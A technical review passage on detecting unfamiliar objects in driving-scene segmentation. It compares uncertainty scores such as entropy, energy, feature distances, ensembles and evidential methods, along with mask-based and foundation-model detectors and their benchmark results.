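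Entropy can distinguish some pixels that have the same maximum probability. Suppose one pixel is 50% car and 50% van, and another is 50% road with 5% for each of ten other classes. The highest probability is 50% for both, but the entropies are 0.69 and 1.84. Doubt between two similar classes usually comes from a familiar object, while doubt spread over eleven classes is a stronger sign of an unfamiliar one. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Wasserstein-Based Evidential Uncertainty for Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (Brosch, Eldesokey and colleagues, 2026) reports results for both scores on four test sets. Entropy had the higher AP on all four, for example 47.1% against 30.1% on LostAndFound-NoKnown, but its FPR95 was worse on RoadObstacle21, at 26.7% against 16.6%.

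The best-known failure is overconfidence on unknown objects, but these scores also raise false alarms on familiar ones. Where road meets pavement, the network splits its probability between the two classes, so the whole border gets a high score. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) point out in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* that a network with many similar classes also spreads its probability among them, so a familiar object can get a high score only because its exact class is hard to determine.

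Hendrycks and colleagues tested the probability of a catch-all "background" class, which should contain everything outside the other classes, as an uncertainty score on the simulated StreetHazards scenes. It did worse than maximum softmax probability, with an FPR95 of 69.0% compared with 33.7%. The model apparently learns to associate the background class with the particular things in its training pixels, and a sofa on the road doesn't look like any of them.

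### Logits and energy

The maximum-logit score skips the softmax:

score = −maxₖ *fₖ*.

If the logits for car, van and pedestrian are (5, 5, 0), the maximum probability falls to about 50%, but the maximum logit is still 5, the same as for an unmistakable car with logits of (5, 1, 0). A score based on the maximum logit therefore doesn't count doubt about the kind of vehicle as unfamiliarity. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that something similar happens at borders, where one class's logit rises as the other's falls and the maximum stays about level. In their tests, replacing the maximum softmax probability with the maximum logit cut FPR95 from 33.7% to 26.5% on StreetHazards and from 24.5% to 14.0% on BDD-Anomaly. The maximum logit still produced many false alarms at borders, though fewer than the softmax.

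Logits have no fixed scale, which makes the score awkward to carry over from one network to another. Brosch and colleagues found logits between about −550 and 1,500 in DeepLabV3+, a convolutional segmentation network, and mostly between −30 and 5 in SegFormer, a transformer. Classes within one network differ too. *Standardized Max Logits* (2021) corrects for this with statistics from the training images:

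score = −(*fₖ* − *μₖ*) / *σₖ*,

where *k* is the predicted class, and *μₖ* and *σₖ* are the mean and standard deviation of the highest logit over training pixels with that prediction. Suppose the highest logit averages 12 for road and 7 for bicycle, with a standard deviation of 2 for both. A pixel labelled road with a logit of 8 is then two standard deviations below normal, while a bicycle pixel with a logit of 7 is perfectly ordinary. The raw maximum logit would rank the bicycle as the stranger of the two.

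The method then replaces the scores at class borders with those of nearby pixels and smooths the map. It needs no retraining and adds negligible computation. Its weak point is probably its reliance on training statistics, because rain or a new city may shift the logits of every class at once. Smoothing could also blur out small, distant objects.

Energy takes all the logits into account:

E = −*T* log Σₖ exp(*fₖ*/*T*).

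The temperature *T* is usually 1, which makes the energy the negative log of the softmax denominator, as *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) explains. As *T* approaches 0, the energy approaches the negative of the highest logit, so the maximum logit score is in effect a special case of the energy score.

Two pixels with logits of (5, 1, 0) and (1, −3, −4) have the same maximum softmax probability and entropy but different energies. For the first, the exponentials are 148.4, 2.7 and 1.0, which add up to 152.1. The highest probability is 148.4/152.1, or 0.976, and the energy is −log 152.1, or −5.02. For the second, the exponentials are 2.718, 0.050 and 0.018, which add up to 2.786. The highest probability is again 0.976, but the energy is −1.02. Each of the second pixel's logits is lower by 4, which raises the energy by 4 but leaves the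 softmax probabilities, and therefore the entropy, unchanged.

For *T* = 1, log(maxₖ *pₖ*) = maxₖ *fₖ* + E. The log of the softmax confidence is therefore the energy plus the highest logit, and adding that logit cancels most of the difference between the two pixels. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) derives this relation and gives a real example from image classification, in which a familiar and an unfamiliar image had softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99 but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

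*FEVER-OOD* (2024) sets out a theoretical argument for energy. It assumes that exp(*fₖ*(*x*)) is proportional to the joint probability of the input *x* and the class *k*. Summing over the classes then gives something proportional to *p*(*x*), the density of familiar inputs, so E(*x*) equals −log *p*(*x*) plus a constant, and ranking pixels by energy would rank them by rarity. This assumption is weak because ordinary training rewards correct class probabilities, which depend only on the differences between logits, so nothing forces the sum of exponentials to follow the density of the data.

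Whether energy helps therefore has to be tested. *Distributional Uncertainty for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Kim, Jo and colleagues, 2025) compares entropy and energy using the same type of DeepLabV3+ network. On the pasted objects of Fishyscapes Static, the AP was 19.7% with entropy and 36.6% with energy. On the web photographs of RoadAnomaly, both scores had an AP of about 19% and an FPR95 of about 74%.

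### Calibration

A network is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. As *The Road to Safety* puts it, an object classified as a car with 80% confidence should turn out to be a car 80% of the time. The usual measure is expected calibration error. The developer sorts predictions into groups by confidence and computes

ECE = Σᵢ (*nᵢ*/*n*) · |accuracyᵢ − confidenceᵢ|,

where *nᵢ* of the *n* predictions fall into group *i*. A common repair, temperature scaling, divides all logits by one number chosen on validation data. The predicted classes stay the same, while the probabilities become more or less extreme.

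Calibration is measured as an average over familiar data, so a calibrated network can still be confident about unknown objects. A network that labels a million pixels with 99% confidence and gets 990,000 of them right is perfectly calibrated on those pixels. If 500 pixels of a mattress are added, all labelled "road" with 99% confidence, accuracy falls only from 99% to 98.95%. The calibration error hardly changes, even though the network is wrong about every pixel of the mattress.

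Temperature scaling cannot separate the two pixels either. Dividing the logits in the energy example by 2 gives (2.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, −1.5, −2), and the highest probability drops to 0.82 for both. Any other temperature also gives both pixels the same probabilities, because the gaps between logits are the same in both pixels.

Calibration and out-of-distribution detection are separate properties. In *Energy-Aware NECO for Single-Pass Pixel-wise Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation* (Zhang, Huang and Cao, 2026), the segmentation network had a limited gap between confidence and accuracy, but its energy score had an AUROC of only 82%. A good detection score need not be a probability, because any rescaling that keeps the order of the scores leaves AUROC, AP and FPR95 unchanged.

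### Distances between features

Scores based on logits can miss some unknown objects. If a network's last layer maps 256 features linearly to 19 logits, the features can change in at least 237 independent directions without changing the logits. An unknown object may differ from the training data only in those directions.

Mahalanobis distance measures unfamiliarity in the features themselves. For every class, the developer computes the mean *μₖ* and covariance matrix *Cₖ* of the training features. The distance of a new feature vector *z* from the class is

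*dₖ*(*z*) = √((*z* − *μₖ*)ᵀ *Cₖ*⁻¹ (*z* − *μₖ*)),

and the score is the distance to the nearest or the predicted class. The covariance matrix makes the distance depend on how widely the class normally spreads. If a class varies with a standard deviation of 2 along one axis and 1 along another, a point 4 units away along the first axis has a distance of 2, and a point 4 units away along the second has a distance of 4. If the features of a class follow a Gaussian distribution, the squared distance follows a chi-square distribution, which converts it into a probability.

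Nitsch and colleagues compared this with a simpler score, cosine similarity, *z*·*μₖ* / (|*z*| |*μₖ*|), which depends only on the angle between the feature vector and the class mean. They classified cropped objects from KITTI and nuScenes and used photographs from ImageNet, a general image collection, as unknown objects, although some of these photographs show cars. Cosine similarity was among the best scores in every experiment even though it does not account for the spread of the class. The test is fairly easy because ImageNet photographs differ from driving images in camera and composition as well as content.

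The amount of computation depends on the number of features. Nitsch and colleagues used the logits as features, so the vectors were short and added trivial computation. With 256 features and a separate covariance matrix for each of 19 classes, the distances take about 1.2 million multiplications per pixel. Inverting the matrices can also fail. When Hendrycks and colleagues tried Mahalanobis distance with 1,000 classes, they consistently got numerical errors.

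The choice of layer also matters. Hölle, Kellermann and Belagiannis (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested six of the 24 layers of DINOv2, a large general-purpose vision network. Layers 16 and 21 worked best. The early layers contained too little information about the meaning of a scene, and the last one was less useful than those shortly before it.

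Zhang and colleagues use feature geometry in a different way. Features of familiar pixels tend to vary mostly along a few main directions, so they compute the share of a feature vector that lies in those directions:

ratio = |*P*(*z* − *μ*)| / |*z* − *μ*|,

where *μ* is the mean of all familiar features and *P* projects onto the main directions. A low ratio indicates an unfamiliar pixel. An unknown object whose features happen to lie along the familiar directions escapes, and for this reason Zhang and colleagues add the energy. They standardise both quantities on familiar validation images and weight them 0.6 to 0.4. On a small subset of the driving dataset MUAD, the combination had an AUROC of 85.4%, compared with 82.8% for the ratio and 81.7% for energy alone. The gain is real but modest, and they did not report AP, so it is hard to judge how many of the alarms would be false.

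Feature scores typically fail by reacting to the surroundings. Learned embedding density is one such score, and its performance dropped sharply on the varied road surfaces of RoadObstacle21. *The Road to Safety* makes the more basic objection that distance in feature space need not reflect how wrong the network's answer will be.

### Disagreement between networks

The networks in a deep ensemble learn from the same data but start from different random weights. *The Road to Safety* reports that giving each network a different part of the data made ensembles worse. Monte Carlo dropout imitates an ensemble with one network by switching off random activations in every pass. Either way, the developer has *M* predictions *p*₁, …, *p_M* for each pixel and their average *p̄*. The mutual information between the prediction and the choice of network is

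MI = H(*p̄*) − (1/*M*) Σₘ H(*pₘ*).

The first term is the total uncertainty, and the second is the average uncertainty of the individual networks, which estimates the aleatoric part. Their difference is the epistemic part. It equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, between the individual predictions and *p̄*.

If one network predicts (0.9, 0.1) for car and van and another predicts (0.1, 0.9), their average is (0.5, 0.5), with an entropy of 0.69. Each prediction alone has an entropy of 0.33, so the mutual information is about 0.37. If both networks predict (0.5, 0.5), the average and its entropy are the same, but each prediction also has an entropy of 0.69, so the mutual information is 0. The entropy of the average alone therefore cannot distinguish the two cases. Some published comparisons have this limitation. For example, the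 ensemble that Zhang and colleagues used as a baseline scored pixels by the entropy of the average, so its AUROC of 81.2% is little evidence of how well mutual information would perform.

An ensemble of five networks takes five times the computation of one, and Monte Carlo dropout takes one forward pass per sample. A single network with a shared body and several output branches takes less computation, and a developer can train each branch to imitate one member of a full ensemble. The branches still produce the separate predictions needed to compute mutual information.

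Disagreement fails when all the networks make the same mistake, which is quite likely because they learned from the same images. If every network labels the mattress "road" with 98% confidence, the mutual information is zero. The evidence on whether the extra passes help enough to justify the extra computation is mixed, and rather discouraging for dropout. In tests by Kim and colleagues, the AP of Monte Carlo dropout stayed within 0.7 percentage points of plain entropy on all five test sets. Hendrycks and colleagues scored pixels by the variance between dropout passes. Their FPR95 was better than that of maximum softmax probability on BDD-Anomaly, at 16.6%, but far worse on StreetHazards, at 79.4%.

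Results for full ensembles disagree even more. Brosch and colleagues report an AP of 1.1% for an ensemble on RoadObstacle21, compared with 15.7% for maximum softmax probability. Several of their baseline figures match those Chan and colleagues published in 2021, so the baselines probably did not run on the same network as the new method, and the ensemble may have been a poor one. On the LiDAR scans of STU, by contrast, an ensemble clearly beat the highest logit. Zhang and colleagues also found that their ensemble raised fewer false alarms than the combined score when the threshold had to catch nearly every unknown pixel, and a safety monitor may need such a threshold.

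### Evidence for each class

Evidential networks try to obtain the same separation from a single pass. Instead of one set of probabilities, the network outputs a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible sets of probabilities. It computes a non-negative amount of evidence *eₖ* for each of *K* classes, for instance by setting negative logits to zero. Then

*αₖ* = *eₖ* + 1,  *S* = Σₖ *αₖ*,  *pₖ* = *αₖ*/*S*,  *u* = *K*/*S*.

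The score is *u*, often called vacuity. With 19 classes and no evidence, *S* is 19, every class has a probability of 1/19, and *u* is 1. With 171 units of evidence for road, *S* is 190, the probability of road is 91%, and *u* is 0.1. If the 171 units are split equally between road and pavement, the evidence conflicts and each class gets about 46%, but *u* is still 0.1 because the total amount of evidence is the same.

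The developer has to train the network for this, which can make ordinary segmentation less accurate. Brosch and colleagues argue that the usual squared-error loss pushes predictions towards certainty, so they use losses derived from the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. DeepLabV3+ reached a mean IoU of 80.1% on Cityscapes with ordinary training, but only between 51% and 63%, depending on the settings, with the version of the loss they chose for detecting unknown objects. SegFormer dropped by only about 3.4 points, from 84.0%. Brosch and colleagues call the drop "comparatively small", which is fair for SegFormer but not for DeepLabV3+.

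Their detection results are just as uneven. On RoadAnomaly21, the evidential DeepLabV3+ had an AP of 57.9%, while the next best score in the comparison was 42.8%. On RoadObstacle21, its AP was only 7.1%, compared with 28.4% for plain entropy. The paper's conclusion nevertheless claims "particularly clear gains" on RoadObstacle21.

Evidential scores also depend on seemingly minor details, such as how logits are converted to evidence. About 12% of SegFormer's pixels had only negative logits, so setting negative values to zero left them with no evidence, even where the predicted class was valid. Brosch and colleagues had to switch to a smoother function, log(1 + exp(*f*)), which is always positive. More fundamentally, training on familiar images does not force the network to assign low evidence to unknown objects.

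Kim and colleagues use a two-way version, the Beta distribution, with *α* for familiar and *β* for unfamiliar. They compute its variance, *αβ* / ((*α* + *β*)² (*α* + *β* + 1)), and use it in training an existing detector. On RoadAnomaly, this raised AP from 71.6% to 75.5%, but FPR95 got slightly worse, from 17.7% to 18.5%. The variance would be a risky score by itself because it is high only when there is little evidence either way, so a pixel with strong evidence of being unfamiliar would get a low score.

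### Rebuilding the image

An autoencoder compresses an image and rebuilds it. After training on ordinary street scenes, it should rebuild familiar things well and strange ones badly. The score for a pixel is the squared difference |*x* − *x̂*|² between its original and rebuilt colour. It does not depend on the segmentation network, so it avoids false alarms at class borders.

Reconstruction error works for faults in manufactured products and for some medical images, where normal images look much alike. Streets vary far more in layout and lighting. In the tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, reconstruction error had an FPR95 of 91.7% on StreetHazards and 74.1% on BDD-Anomaly, the worst of the six scores on both. A more promising variant generates an image from the predicted segmentation. If the network has labelled a mattress "road", the generated image shows bare asphalt there, and comparing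 it with the camera image exposes the mistake. Both variants need a second network in the vehicle, and any detail it draws badly, such as foliage, can look like an unknown object.

### Separating rare classes from unknown ones

Most of these scores confuse unknown objects with rare familiar ones. Cityscapes contains endless road and sky but comparatively few bicycles, so a network is often unsure about a bicycle, and a detector that looks for uncertainty flags it. Hölle and colleagues built a score against this problem. It asks how much more likely a feature vector *x* is among unknown objects than among known ones:

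LR(*x*) = *p*_out(*x*) / *p*_in(*x*).

A bicycle and an unknown object may both be rare in the training data, but the ratio is low for the bicycle if its features are still rarer among unknown objects. For two fully specified distributions, a threshold on this ratio is the best possible test, by a classical result called the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Estimating two densities over 1,024 features is hopeless, however. Hölle and colleagues avoid it by training a classifier to separate the two kinds of feature. If both are equally common in training, Bayes' rule gives

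LR(*x*) = P(unknown | *x*) / P(known | *x*).

Nobody has a sample of all unknown objects, so they cut objects out of COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and paste them into Cityscapes images. These stand-ins are an imperfect sample, and an ordinary classifier may become very confident about features that lie far from anything it has learned. The second part of the method is to make the classifier evidential. It outputs evidence *e*₁ for unknown and *e*₀ for known, and the score becomes

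(*e*₁ + 1) / (*e*₀ + 1).

Adding 1 to both the numerator and the denominator keeps the score from becoming extreme where the classifier has seen little data. For example, if the evidence is 3 for unknown and 0.03 for known, the plain ratio is 100, but the score is (3 + 1) / (0.03 + 1) ≈ 3.9. With no evidence for either, the score is 1.

Hölle and colleagues first illustrate this with one-dimensional data from two overlapping Gaussians, centred on −0.4 and 0.4. Far from the centre, the ordinary classifier becomes confident while the evidential one becomes more uncertain. The ordinary classifier's confidence, which they call overconfidence, is justified in this example because one Gaussian's density at *x* = 6 is about 120 times the other's. The evidential classifier's caution helps only if the real unknown objects differ from the stand-ins, so the driving results are better evidence. Those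 results compare the evidential classifier with an ordinary one of the same design, trained on the same data.

| Test set | AP, ordinary | AP, evidential | FPR95, ordinary | FPR95, evidential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadAnomaly21 | 92.6% | 94.2% | 7.7% | 5.8% |
| RoadObstacle21 | 86.6% | 91.1% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| LostAndFound-NoKnown | 73.7% | 80.9% | 6.6% | 1.2% |
| RoadAnomaly | 91.3% | 93.0% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
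| Fishyscapes Static | 92.9% | 95.4% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| Average | 87.4% | 90.9% | 4.4% | 2.5% |

The evidential version is better in every row. The gain is largest on LostAndFound-NoKnown, whose boxes and pallets look least like the COCO objects, as one would expect if the method compensates for poor stand-ins. The results do not count false alarms by class. FPR95 covers all familiar pixels, most of which are road, buildings and sky, so the benefit for bicycles is still an inference.

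Hölle and colleagues also claim the lowest average FPR95 among current methods, which is doubtful. Most of the other methods have results for only some of the five test sets, so the averages cover different data. The paper gives an average of 3.5% for UNO, a detector trained on more data, but the four values it lists for UNO average 2.4%. Hölle and colleagues' method averages 2.8% on the same four test sets.

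The classifier is tiny, with three layers that process one feature vector at a time. Hölle and colleagues call the overhead negligible but give no running times. The features come from DINOv2, so the claim holds only for a vehicle whose perception already runs on that network. Any other vehicle would have to run a second, large network on every frame.

### Choosing a score

Limited access to the network rules out many ways of computing an uncertainty score. The table lists the scores each kind of access allows and how much computation they need while driving.

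| What the developer has | Scores to try | Extra computation per frame |
|---|---|---|
| Class probabilities only | Entropy, maximum softmax probability | Almost none |
| Logits | Energy, maximum logit, standardised maximum logit | Almost none |
| Internal features | Cosine similarity, Mahalanobis distance, feature ratio with energy | Small for short feature vectors, large for long ones |
| Several trained networks, or one with dropout | Mutual information | One full pass per network or sample |
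| Freedom to retrain the network | Evidential vacuity | Almost none, but segmentation may get worse |
| Suitable features and stand-in objects | Evidential likelihood ratio | Small if the vehicle already computes the features |
| Room for a second network | Difference between the image and one generated from the segmentation | One further network |

If the developer has access to the logits, energy and maximum logit are the sensible scores to start with, since *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) and much other work treat the maximum logit as a baseline that needs no extra training. A score that takes more compute should have to beat them on the developer's own recordings, and Monte Carlo dropout often won't. If there is enough compute for several passes, a small ensemble is probably a better use of it, as long as the developer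 computes mutual information and not just the entropy of the average prediction. Networks that predict whole masks instead of single pixels need adapted versions of these scores.

The choice of score depends as much on the type of shift as on the budget. For unknown objects on familiar streets, the likelihood ratio has the strongest results here, provided the developer can find stand-ins that resemble what might lie on the road. For changes in weather, light or place, a better starting point is a feature density, such as the Gaussian mixture model that separated Indian from German streets almost perfectly. The same sensitivity is a drawback in an object detector, where it can cause false alarms on new kinds of asphalt. Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose data with little variation in weather, so their results don't show how well a score detects weather changes.

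The natural score for aleatoric uncertainty, such as that caused by blur or fog, is the average entropy of the ensemble members' predictions. Mutual information should stay low in these cases.

Most of these scores give one value per pixel, so a monitor that judges the whole frame must combine them into a single score. Averaging is simple but hides small objects. A ball of 200 pixels fills about 0.01% of a Cityscapes image, so even an extreme score there barely changes the mean. *Better than Average* (2026) argues for taking the values' locations in the image into account when combining them. A compact patch of high scores in the lane ahead can then count for more than the same number of high-scoring pixels scattered along the edges of buildings.

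## Finding unfamiliar objects in camera images and LiDAR scans

Scoring pixels by maximum softmax probability gives an AP of 15.7% on the staged obstacles of RoadObstacle21, while the best camera detectors of 2026 exceed 95%. Better scoring formulas explain only part of that gain. Researchers also changed the network, first to one that predicts whole masks and then to one that reuses features from very large vision models. Many also trained the network on stand-ins for unknown objects. LiDAR detectors started later, and the best one still misses about three quarters of the unknown objects in STU's test set.

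### From pixels to masks

A conventional segmentation network decides about each pixel separately, so half of a crate may score as unfamiliar and the other half as road. Mask2Former, a segmentation network from 2022, predicts regions instead. It has a fixed set of queries, for example 100, and each query produces a mask and a list of class probabilities. The mask *mᵢ* gives every pixel a value between 0 and 1 for belonging to the region. The probabilities *pᵢ* describe what the region is, with an extra "void" entry for regions that match no known class. The score of class *k* at a pixel is the sum over all queries:

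*qₖ* = Σᵢ *pᵢ*(*k*) *mᵢ*.

Unlike softmax probabilities, these scores need not add up to one. If no query claims a pixel for a known class, they all stay close to zero. RbA (2023), short for "rejected by all", relies on this. Shoeb and colleagues give its score as

RbA = −Σₖ tanh(*qₖ*).

Suppose a query covers a car with a mask value of 0.95 and a car probability of 0.95. The class score is then 0.90 and RbA is −0.72. If only faint masks cover a mattress, its class scores might add up to 0.1, which gives an RbA of about −0.1. The higher value indicates a less familiar object. A kerb pixel with scores of 0.5 for road and 0.5 for pavement has an RbA of −0.92, which indicates a familiar object, whereas maximum softmax probability would give the pixel a high OOD score.

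Mask2Anomaly (2023) applies maximum softmax probability to masks. According to *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving*, it multiplies each mask by its class probabilities and combines the results over all masks before finding the most likely class. This amounts to a score of 1 − maxₖ *qₖ*. The kerb pixel would get 0.5, so the formula alone does not remove false alarms at borders. Mask2Anomaly also trains the network to keep the masks of known objects apart from those of stand-ins, and it refines the masks afterwards. UNO (2024) adds a query that learns the stand-in objects, and its score combines that query's output with the void probability.

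These additions help outline whole objects. RbA has the highest AP in the RoadObstacle21 comparison by Shoeb and colleagues, but its component F1 is only 57.4%. Mask2Anomaly and UNO each have a slightly lower AP, 93.2%, but higher F1 scores of 68.2% and 77.7%, respectively.

Mask scores fail when the mask of a known class covers the object. If the road mask continues across a flat mattress, the road score stays high and RbA does not flag the mattress. The *Road-Aware* method looks for the opposite case, where the object leaves a hole in the road mask. It fills in the outline of the road and treats any gap in the original mask as a candidate object. CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, then compares each candidate with descriptions of the 19 Cityscapes classes, and the method discards candidates that match one with more than 80% confidence. On the validation images of Fishyscapes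 Lost and Found, this raised the AP of Maskomaly, an earlier method that needs no extra training, from 17.2% to 67.4%. Both methods depend on specific queries, such as number 20 for the road, which the researchers identified by trial. A developer who retrained the network would probably have to find them again.

Shoeb and colleagues also object that such methods rarely transfer to networks without Mask2Former's queries. RbA and UNO use Swin-L, an image network with about 200 million parameters. Shoeb and colleagues consider this network impractical for real-time use in a vehicle.

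### Outlier exposure and what the detector learns

Most of the mask-based detectors above get part of their accuracy from outlier exposure. The developer pastes objects from a general image collection such as COCO or ADE20K into street scenes and continues training the network. Depending on the method, the training objective rewards high entropy, low logits for the known classes, or a prediction of "unknown" on the pasted pixels. The network keeps learning the ordinary classes from all other pixels.

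This training can improve detection greatly. Shoeb and colleagues scored the same type of network by entropy with and without it. With the training, AP rose from 42.7% to 81.5% on RoadObstacle21 and from 36.9% to 85.4% on LostAndFound-NoKnown, while mean IoU on the known classes fell by about two points. A detector that is already good gains less. On RoadObstacle21, adding stand-ins raises RbA's AP from 87.9% to 95.1% and lowers its FPR95 from 3.3% to 0.08%, but RbA lost 2.5 points of mean IoU in the tests by Shoeb and colleagues.

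A detector trained on stand-ins for unfamiliar objects may learn what the stand-ins look like instead of what makes an object unfamiliar. Shoeb and colleagues ask whether an object is still out-of-distribution once the network has trained on it. Their question applies to existing benchmarks. COCO contains cows, sheep and horses, and the "unknown" objects in the RoadAnomaly photographs also include animals, so part of that test may measure how well the detector recognizes objects from its training data.

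PEBAL, a 2022 detector that trains on pasted objects, has an AP of 92.1% on the validation images of Fishyscapes Static, whose unknown objects are also pasted. Its AP is only 58.8% on the staged objects of Fishyscapes Lost and Found and 5.0% on RoadObstacle21. Testing PEBAL only on Fishyscapes Static would therefore greatly overestimate its performance on the other two datasets. Pasting does not explain the whole difference, because the road surfaces in RoadObstacle21 are also less familiar.

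In *LARAD*, Mu, Chen and Xu (2026) call the problem "texture bias". A pasted sofa differs from the street in texture, and the detector can learn to look for that difference. To avoid this, they cut background objects out of Cityscapes itself and placed them on the road, where they match the scene but do not belong. They removed implausible results, such as floating objects, by hand and kept over 6,000 images.

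Mu and colleagues' detector, LARAD, had an AP of 89.4% on RoadAnomaly when trained with pasted COCO objects, 92.1% after they added a second set of road anomalies, and 94.1% after they added their own images. These gains are only weak evidence for the remedy, because each addition also gave the detector more training data. A better test would hold the number of images constant. LARAD still flags distant mountains, an error they attribute to textures and layouts absent from the training scenes.

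### Features from large pretrained models

Recent detectors use models such as DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learn from huge collections of unlabeled images. These models' features separate many kinds of object that have no class in Cityscapes. A developer can therefore leave the model unchanged and only work out what the features of familiar things look like.

PixOOD finds unfamiliar objects without using stand-in objects. *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (2026), by de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues, explains the method. DINOv2 divides the image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels and computes a feature vector *z* for each. For every class *c*, PixOOD then computes a logit, using a small network trained on the Cityscapes labels, and the distance from *z* to the nearest of 1,000 stored examples of that class. An ordinary piece of road has a high road logit and a short distance to the stored road examples.

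PixOOD fits a two-dimensional Gaussian distribution to these pairs of numbers and forms a likelihood ratio *r* between familiar and unfamiliar patches. It then converts the ratio into a rank. *F_c*(*r*) is the share of familiar patches of class *c* whose ratio is no higher, and the OOD score is

*s* = 1 − max_c *F_c*(*r*).

A patch scores 0.98 if it ranks above only 2% of familiar road patches and above an even smaller share of the familiar patches in every other class. The rank makes the score easier to interpret than a logit, since at most about 2% of familiar road patches would look as strange. This guarantee holds only for roads like those in the training data.

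OodDINO (2025) uses large models as a second stage. According to Mu and colleagues, it converts a first detector's pixel scores into boxes and passes them to SAM, a model that outlines whatever object a point or box indicates. This cleans up ragged detections and removes false alarms. However, Shoeb and colleagues point out that in such pipelines, SAM will not find an object that the first detector missed.

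*SAFe*, published in September 2026, combines both ideas. It takes feature maps from two frozen DINOv3 models, a transformer that is good at recognising what a large region is and a convolutional network that keeps more local detail. For each of three feature maps it trains a normalizing flow, a reversible network that maps features onto a simple distribution so that their exact density can be calculated. The flow learns a separate density *p*(*z*|*y*) for every known class *y*, and the overall density is

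*p*(*z*) = Σ_y *P*(*y*) *p*(*z*|*y*),

where *P*(*y*) is how common the class is in training. SAFe puts the densities from the three maps on a common scale and adds them up, and low values indicate unfamiliar regions.

The next step uses SAM3, a newer version of SAM that also accepts text. SAFe first uses it to outline everything in the image and averages the score within each outline. SAFe then prompts it with "road", "sidewalk", "terrain", "vegetation" and "sky", and gives those areas the lowest score in the image. This removes false alarms such as those caused by a drawing on the asphalt.

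The paper's experiments suggest that pretraining matters more than the choice of network. A single flow on the same convolutional network averaged 51.9% AP over three validation sets with weights learned from ImageNet labels and 68.7% with DINOv3 weights. The DINOv3 transformer reached 77.5%, and all three feature maps together reached 82.5%.

The benefit of SAM3 is less clear. On Fishyscapes Lost and Found, it raised SAFe's AP from 60.4% to 81.3%, but also raised FPR95 from 2.5% to 11.0%. Part of the rise in FPR95 may be because SAM3 sometimes classifies a small obstacle as road, which gives the obstacle the lowest possible score. SAFe could miss a fallen branch in the same way if SAM3 classifies it as vegetation. SAFe also takes 7.7 seconds per image on a workstation graphics card, and SAM3 accounts for three quarters of that time. A car at 50 km/h travels 107 metres in 7.7 seconds, so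 the full method is currently better suited to searching recordings for unusual objects than to driving.

SAFe and PixOOD avoid labelled stand-ins, but the objection to outlier exposure still partly applies to them. The benchmarks test objects that are unfamiliar relative to Cityscapes, such as sofas, dogs and suitcases, but the large models that supply the features were probably trained on images of them.

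### Camera results and why the rankings are unequal

The first table gives AP and FPR95 on the two tracks of SegmentMeIfYouCan. The figures for SAFe, RbA, UNO and PixOOD come from the SAFe paper, and those for LARAD, Mask2Anomaly and OodDINO come from the LARAD paper.

| Method | Labelled stand-ins | Main networks | RoadAnomaly21, AP / FPR95 | RoadObstacle21, AP / FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RbA | Yes | Mask2Former with Swin-L | 94.5% / 4.6% | 95.1% / 0.1% |
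| Mask2Anomaly | Yes | Mask2Former | 88.7% / 14.6% | 93.3% / 0.2% |
| UNO | Yes | Mask2Former with Swin-L | 96.3% / 2.0% | 93.2% / 0.2% |
| PixOOD | No | DINOv2, large version | 68.9% / 54.3% | 88.9% / 0.3% |
| OodDINO | Depends on the first detector | A first detector, then SAM | 85.6% / 7.7% | 94.5% / 0.05% |
| LARAD | Yes | DINOv2, large version | 96.6% / 2.5% | 90.6% / 0.07% |
| SAFe | No | Two large DINOv3 models and SAM3 | 95.9% / 4.1% | 95.5% / 0.04% |

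SAFe leads on RoadObstacle21, while LARAD has the highest AP and UNO the lowest FPR95 on RoadAnomaly21. The SAFe paper claims the best RoadAnomaly21 AP among methods built on large pretrained models, but its comparison leaves out LARAD, which uses DINOv2 and scores slightly higher. RoadAnomaly21 has only 100 images, so a difference of less than a point between the leaders is weak evidence that one method is better.

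The ranking also does not show which idea works best, because the methods differ in stand-ins, network size and later processing. One experiment in the SAFe paper partly separates these factors by using SAM3 to refine PixOOD's scores in the same way as SAFe's. PixOOD's AP on RoadAnomaly rose from 66.4% to 77.8%, still well below SAFe's 93.7%. SAM3 therefore explains some of SAFe's lead over PixOOD, and the rest comes from the features and the density model.

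Published figures for the same method can differ wildly, as the second table shows for PixOOD.

| Method | RoadAnomaly, AP / FPR95 | Fishyscapes Lost and Found, AP / FPR95 | Fishyscapes Static, AP / FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RbA | 85.4% / 6.9% | 70.8% / 6.3% | 75.5% / 3.5% |
| Mask2Anomaly | 79.7% / 13.5% | 69.4% / 9.5% | 95.2% / 0.8% |
| UNO, in SAFe's comparison | 88.5% / 7.4% | 81.8% / 1.3% | 98.0% / 0.04% |
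| PixOOD, in SAFe's comparison | 66.4% / 27.9% | 40.6% / 8.9% | 96.6% / 0.2% |
| PixOOD, in LARAD's comparison | 96.4% / 4.3% | 93.6% / 0.5% | – |
| OodDINO, in LARAD's comparison | 87.1% / 4.8% | – | – |
| LARAD | 94.1% / 4.0% | 77.8% / 11.6% | 98.0% / 0.04% |
| SAFe | 93.7% / 5.8% | 81.3% / 11.0% | 99.6% / 0.004% |

One comparison ranks PixOOD as the best method on Fishyscapes Lost and Found, while another ranks it as by far the worst. The two comparisons cite different versions of PixOOD, from 2024 and 2026, and may also have scored different parts of the image, but neither explanation is certain. Published figures for OodDINO and RbA also conflict. *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation with Foundation Models* (Nayal, Salloum and colleagues, 2025) lists their average precision on RoadAnomaly as 95.2% and 90.3%. A developer choosing between detectors should run all the candidates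 with the same code on the same images.

SAFe's results in the second table are probably also somewhat optimistic, because SAFe used these three datasets to choose between designs. The leading methods now score almost the same on Fishyscapes Static.

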